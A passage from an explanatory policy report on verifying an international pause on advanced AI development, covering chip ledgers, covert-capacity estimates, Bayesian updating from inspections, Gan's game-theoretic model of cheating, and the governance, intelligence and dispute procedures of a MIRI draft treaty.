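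Without new supply, the hidden chips would eventually wear out, but probably not before they could do a dangerous amount of computation. Over five years, 100,000 of them could do about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the illustrative danger level. Better algorithms would let a state achieve more with the same amount of computation.

This is a good argument for finding chips before destroying them. A state would take a serious risk if it dismantled its declared stock while many of its rival's chips were still unaccounted for. The risk would be much smaller if it waited until both states' estimated covert capacity was below the caps. A milder option is to heavily restrict the supply of new chips and let research continue. One participant in the debate over Plan A guessed that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years, though that depends on the same disputed link between compute and algorithmic progress.

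### How much doubt to accept

Even with perfect formulas, the authority would have to decide how confident it needs to be. State X's covert capacity of 72,300 uses a 95% upper bound for hidden chips. At 90% confidence, that capacity would be about 65,000, and at 99% about 85,900. If a hidden project could last only one year, the cap would be 80,100, and State X, with the same chips, would comply at 95% confidence but violate the treaty at 99%.

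Nuclear negotiators faced a similar choice in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept and how much spying it would risk in return. Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

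A compute treaty might make a similar compromise by exempting clusters too small to find. The exemption would be safe only if a state could not combine enough exempt clusters to matter.

Governments may be tempted to demand near-certainty instead because the stakes are so high. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns against worst-case thinking and planning. The graver the possible consequences, the harder it is for governments to stop thinking about the worst cases. The United States, for example, never quite stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. The paper also observes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though technology limited it too.

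Worst-case assumptions are especially damaging here because they multiply. If the authority assumed that a project could stay hidden for ten years instead of three, and that better algorithms had lowered the danger level to 10^25 FLOP, the covert cap would fall from 26,700 to about 80. If the authority also used 99% confidence and assumed that inspectors missed 6% of declared computing time, its estimate of State X's covert capacity would rise to about 132,900. Each assumption is defensible alone, but together they would require State X to cut its covert capacity by more than 99.9%. State X could not prove that it had done so and would probably refuse to sign, leaving its rivals with no cap on its chips.

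## Updating the ledgers and settling disputes over them

A state can end up over a cap because it acquired more chips, because inspectors learned something about chips it already had, or because the cap was lowered after researchers found a way to build the forbidden AI with less compute. The treaty authority should record these changes separately, because each needs different evidence and a different response.

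### When the chips change

The authority should change its chip count only after someone has verified an event, and it should enter the event in both ledgers at once. Suppose State X installed 50,000 new H100-equivalents in a data centre open to inspectors, who miss 1% of the computing time there. Its breakout stock would rise by 50,000, but its covert capacity by only 500. Destroying 50,000 declared chips would have the opposite effect.

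Scher and colleagues would have each state update its register of chips at least every 90 days. State X's illustrative breakout time is 29 days, so it could install a large stock of chips and use it between two updates. The draft agreement closes most of this gap by controlling the movement of AI chips. A state must give 14 days' notice before anyone moves them, the treaty's technical body must approve the move, and inspectors may watch it. The authority could update its ledgers from these notices and check the ledgers against the register. The draft would also let the Executive Council limit annual production of AI chips to replacements and modest growth, so that no state's count could rise very fast.

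### When the evidence changes

An inspection or an informant's report changes the authority's estimate without changing the number of chips. The authority can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far the estimate should move, based on how much more likely the evidence would be if the state were cheating than if it were not.

Suppose the authority thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has a hidden project. It then makes a search that would find such a project 80% of the time, and finds nothing. Among 1,000 states in this position, 100 would have a project and the search would find 80 of them. The other 20 would be among the 920 states where the search came up empty. The chance of a hidden project is now:

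(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2%

A second search that found nothing would reduce this chance from 2% to about 0.4%, but only if it could find projects that the first one missed. Searches often share a blind spot, such as sites below the detection limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. *Is a pause enforceable*, a LessWrong post, argues that this limit determines how small a training run a pause can prevent. If the missed projects are all at sites below the limit, another satellite survey will miss them too, and the chance stays at 2% however many surveys the authority runs. If half of the misses come from the blind spot and half from bad luck, such as cloud cover, a second survey lowers the chance to 1.2%, and further surveys could not bring it below 1.1%.

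The authority would therefore learn more from a different kind of search than from repeating the same one. Sales records might reveal a small site that satellites can't pick out, and an informant might reveal a site with no sales records.

The same reasoning applies to the upper bound in the covert ledger. The best guess for State X's missing chips is 30,000, and the upper bound is 62,900. Suppose, again for illustration, that a nationwide search has an 80% chance of finding a hidden stock of more than 40,000 chips but always misses a smaller one. If the search found nothing, the upper bound would fall to about 47,700. Further searches that found nothing would bring the bound closer to 40,000, but they could not show whether State X had hidden 30,000.

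A search that finds nothing also becomes less informative over time, because a state could start a project the day after the inspectors left. If the authority thought there was a 3% chance of a new project each year, its estimate of the chance that the state has a project would rise from 2% back to about 5% after a year.

The IAEA's method for judging a whole country reduces the problem of shared blind spots. According to Krawec, the agency's analysts reach a conclusion about each state about once a year from three sources of information: what the state reports, what inspectors find, and everything else, including news, trade data and tips from other states. They compare the three sources, so a state that falsified its reports would also have to fool inspectors and leave nothing suspicious in public.

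Krawec looked at 24 of the IAEA's tools to see which could work for AI. She considers a database of public information the most promising, because nobody needs a government's permission to build one. The IAEA's version collects news reports, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and predicts its relevance, and an analyst responsible for that country then confirms or discards it. A version for AI could add patents and shipping records for computer hardware. It would be a cheap independent check, though Krawec accepts that its coverage would be incomplete. Coverage would probably be worst for states that control their press.

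Krawec gives voluntary reporting a middling score. Under the IAEA's scheme, states can share extra trade data or report monthly instead of yearly. She imagines AI companies doing something similar, but a state could too, for instance by sharing its factory records before anyone demanded them. She gives the lowest score to the hardware inventories discussed earlier, though they would be the most useful to a ledger.

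### When the danger level changes

Better algorithms lower the caps even if no chips move. If the compute needed for the forbidden AI fell threefold in a year, State X's covert cap would fall from about 26,700 H100-equivalents to 8,900. The breakout cap would fall from 325,000 to about 108,000, and State X's breakout time would drop from 29 days to less than ten. After the three remedies described earlier, State X's covert capacity was 26,000, just under the cap. A year later, the same capacity would be nearly three times the new cap.

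Scher and colleagues use the historical rate of threefold a year. At Epoch AI's more recent best guess of tenfold a year, the cap would be about 2,700 after one year. Scher and colleagues point out that the size of the clusters inspectors need to monitor would shrink at the same rate as the cap. At threefold a year, their limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about five after one year and less than one after three, so inspectors would eventually have to worry about consumer computers.

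The authority should apply any change in the danger level to every state on the same date. It also has to avoid counting the same discovery twice. If a new method halves the compute needed, the authority should halve the caps but not also count each hidden chip as two.

Evidence of progress would be hard to collect during a pause, because researchers who broke the rules would not publish. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could test models trained within the permitted limits to see whether a given amount of compute was producing stronger ones. It would also watch for new prompting methods that made old models more capable. *AI breakout time* proposes that if someone released an open-weight model stronger than the treaty allows, the authority should reduce the number of chips anyone may hold, since every state would then be starting closer to the danger level.

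Who may change the cap matters as much as the evidence. In the MIRI draft, the Director-General of the technical body can tighten a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, so either the United States or China could restore the old limit by vetoing the change. A safer arrangement would cut the cap automatically each year, at a rate the parties agreed in advance, unless both countries voted to stop the cut.

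Raising a cap should take longer. Finke surveyed the main treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment and found that none sets out conditions under which it would end altogether. He suggests starting an AI agreement with a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions should track the real danger as closely as possible, even though progress in safety research is hard to measure. He also warns that companies with money at stake would work hard to meet the letter of any condition. If a council of experts decided instead, governments might disagree with the experts about which risks matter.

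Inspectors could justify raising the covert cap, without any judgement about AI safety, by showing that they can now find a hidden project in less than the three years the cap assumes.

### Gan's model of a shrinking response window

As described earlier, a cheat in Gan's model catches up faster the longer a pause has lasted. Gan also uses the model to examine when two rivals would still choose to keep the agreement.

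Its players are a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. They agree to pause for 36 months, and at each review date each decides whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and control of the technology a further value of 4, which the two sides split equally if both race. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives the following payoffs before the cost of monitoring:

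| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Both sides prefer a joint pause to a race. But without monitoring, each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so they race.

Monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat. If the honest side discovers the cheating in time, it resumes its own development and both sides get the race payoff of 1.0. If it doesn't, the cheating side gets 3.2. Honouring the pause yields 2.5, so cheating has a lower expected payoff once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%.

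How much monitoring that 32% requires depends on the response window, the time the honest side has before the cheat catches up. In the model, discoveries come at random, at an average rate that the two sides choose and fund. A 12-month window requires an average of one discovery every 31 months, and halving the window doubles the required rate. But neither side will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating, which is 1.5 (2.5 minus 1.0). At the cost Gan assumes, spending that much produces an average of one discovery every 18 months, which deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

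The window shrinks because compute keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. Because the leader has stopped, a follower that waits before cheating has the same distance to cover but more chips to use. Its catch-up time, which sets the window, falls from 12 months at the start to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the two sides would no longer be willing to pay for enough monitoring to keep the follower from cheating.

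Gan tests two ways to extend the agreement. In the first, both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and let each other verify it. This makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. In the second, the countries make no commitment on safety research, but the cost of monitoring halves, and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. The game stops there because, with so little of the 36 months left, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

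If compute keeps growing while the two sides' values and costs stay the same, the window will eventually be too short, whatever the exact numbers are. The numbers do affect the dates, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control. The table shows how far the end date moves.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
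| None | 18.9 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

In the last row, a follower with equal compute at the start of the pause would need 4.4 months to catch up, so such close rivals would never begin cooperating unless monitoring became cheaper.

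Gan also runs the model with the much larger risks of the scenario it is based on, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first the leader would be too frightened to restart even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Safety research makes a race less deadly over time, and cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

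The model also favours the follower by assuming that it wins decisively once it passes the paused leader. But Gan calculates that if the leader ignored the cheating and restarted on schedule, it would still be the first to build an AI better than top human experts.

In the model, deterring cheating takes less monitoring than a treaty authority would probably accept. A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unattractive on average, but a state that cheated anyway would escape discovery 68% of the time. By the same formula, achieving a 95% chance of discovery within 12 months would cost each side about 6.7 in the model's units, more than four times what it gains from cooperating.

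In Gan's model, the window shrinks because the two sides' compute grows, so a compute cap would remove the cause. Secret improvements in algorithms could still shrink the window, so the authority would have to keep revising the danger level even if it had frozen the number of chips.

### Who would keep the accounts

In Gan's model, every discovery is true and both sides believe it. Real governments would argue over the evidence, so it matters who collects and judges it. Panda and McKeon distinguish two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often mix up. In one, the IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, and in the other, arms control, rivals check each other under rules they have negotiated.

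Direct checks between rivals can be very intrusive. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament research centre in Sweden. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at a similar post outside a chip factory could count outgoing shipments, but they would have more trouble identifying what was inside because, as Scher and colleagues note, a chip's appearance reveals much less about its function than a missile's does.

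If each rival kept its own ledger, it would trust the figures and could include secret intelligence. But the two ledgers would soon differ, nobody would have the job of reconciling them, and other countries would have to choose which one to believe. An international body like the IAEA would provide a common figure, but the great powers might not trust its staff or accept its findings about them.

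MIRI's draft combines the two. The Coalition Technical Body receives declarations, coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the limits. The Executive Council funds the body, can veto its decisions and appoints its Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. The United States and China also each run their own verification, and the technical body must give them everything it learns.

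The vetoes are a serious weakness. Any country may ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country, far more than the three or seven that Moscow and Washington argued over in the 1963 talks Daley describes. But the council must approve each one by consensus, so China or the United States could block any inspection on its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

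The treaty could fix this by making some inspections automatic. In a comparison of 31 arms control agreements, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) treats the distinction between automatic and requested inspections as one of the features that determine whether a treaty can deter cheating. Automatic inspections also do not imply an accusation. If inspectors visited 15 randomly chosen buildings in each country every year, neither government would have to explain why it was suspicious, and neither could use a veto to protect a particular building.

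The authority could also separate the count of declared chips from the estimates of hidden ones. Both rivals would sign a shared count of declared chips, which inspectors can check by looking. The technical body would publish an estimate of hidden chips based on evidence everyone could see, and each government would keep its own private estimate. Disagreements would then mostly concern the hidden chips, and both rivals could still use the shared count.

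### Military sites and secret intelligence

If the authority counts every chip in a closed military data centre as available for secret work, a centre with 20,000 H100-equivalents would use up three-quarters of the state's covert cap of 26,700. That would give the state a strong reason to accept some kind of check.

The MIRI draft allows sensitive sites to rely more on automatic monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. Scher and colleagues admit that other states might see this as unfair. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that even an inspector standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Some recent Nvidia chips have a feature called confidential computing, which can support claims about a calculation without revealing the data. This is already used on a limited scale for calculations that are not very sensitive,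 but the most secret military work would need much stronger security.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a version of the network taps and repeated calculations described earlier for rivals that do not trust each other. The owner and the inspecting side would each repeat the calculations on computers they trust, then compare the results confidentially. A military might still refuse to let anyone record its network traffic, in which case its chips would stay in the covert ledger.

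Secret intelligence raises the opposite difficulty, because the accuser has something to hide. A government may know about a hidden data centre from an intercepted call or a spy. It could lose that source by publishing the evidence, but if it withheld the evidence, the accused state could fairly say that it had been given no evidence to respond to.

The MIRI draft tries to protect such information with confidential reporting channels and a special division to handle it. States would not have to share what they knew. But the draft also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. Taken literally, this would give China any intelligence about China that the United States had shared. The draft protects the names of informants, but an accused government might work out their identities from their reports. An exception to this requirement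 for intelligence about the United States or China seems essential.

The IAEA has used satellite images and documents from member states to investigate Iran, and intelligence about North Korea's undeclared plutonium led it to demand a special inspection there. The compute authority could likewise use secret intelligence to decide which buildings to inspect, but change the published ledger only on the basis of what inspectors found. This would prevent a state from raising its rival's figure with invented evidence. A state could still keep true intelligence out of the ledger by refusing the inspection, so the authority should treat a refusal as evidence.

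Informants can help by describing things in enough detail for inspectors to check. The MIRI draft would require states to protect them from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum, protections that the nuclear safeguards system lacks. Scher and colleagues also considered paying informants, but worried that governments would see this as bribing citizens to betray their own state.

### False alarms

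Some alarms will be false. Suppose a monitoring system raises an alarm in 80% of states that have a hidden project and 5% of those that don't. If the authority had put the chance of a project at 10%, an alarm should raise it to 64%. If earlier searches had already reduced the chance to 2%, the same alarm should raise it only to about 25%, so three out of four alarms in that situation would be false. The authority should therefore require more evidence before accusing a state with a better record.

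A quick, private first step would keep most false alarms from becoming crises. Under the MIRI draft, a state with a concern about another notifies that state, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the complaining state isn't satisfied, it can go to the council and request a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation.

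With five days for an explanation and one for access, inspectors could enter a building about six days after the complaint, plus the time the council takes to decide. That is fast enough for a suspected secret project, because State X's illustrative covert capacity would need about 400 days to reach the danger level. In an open breakout, six days would be a fifth of the time available, so the authority shouldn't wait for this procedure if a state has expelled its inspectors.

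Mistakes would become dangerous if a state acted on an alarm before anyone had checked it. The MIRI draft allows states to sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort if they have credible evidence of a violation. The council reviews the attack only afterwards, and the attacker may have a veto there too. A state acting on a false alarm could destroy a data centre that complied with the treaty, and its veto might stop the council from ruling that the centre had complied.

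### Over the cap without proof of cheating

State X's covert capacity of 72,300 is far above its cap of 26,700, but nobody has shown that it hid any chips. The MIRI draft has no procedure for this situation, because its Executive Council must find a violation before it can demand more monitoring or make a state give up hardware. A treaty with ledgers would need an intermediate step that requires a state to reduce its figure without anyone accusing it of cheating.

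The right demand depends on what put the state over the cap. If State X had bought too many chips, it could return or destroy them. If the danger level had fallen, every state would face a lower cap at the same time, and the treaty should give them all a period to adjust. If the estimate had risen because State X cancelled inspections, it could let the inspectors back in. State X is actually in the hardest case, where old records are too poor to show what happened to the missing chips.

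The authority might give State X 120 days to respond, the period the MIRI draft allows for registering chip clusters. State X could use the remedies described earlier or open more buildings to inspectors. The authority could refuse to approve new chip deliveries until State X's figure fell below the cap. Making State X switch off declared chips would put pressure on its government but would hardly lower its covert capacity.

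The upper bound would determine only what a state has to fix. The authority could use a lower bound, the amount that the true figure is unlikely to fall below, to decide what other states may accuse a state of. The best guess for State X is 30,000 missing chips, with a standard error of 20,000, so its 95% lower bound is below zero and other states would have no basis for punishing it.

Better records could change that. If State X's factory data cut the standard error to 5,000 and the best guess stayed at 30,000, the upper bound would fall, but the lower bound would rise to about 21,800. The authority could then say with 95% confidence that at least that many chips were missing. They might still be old chips that State X scrapped without keeping the paperwork. But a government that had hidden chips would know in advance what its factory data would show, so it would have good reason to withhold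 the data.
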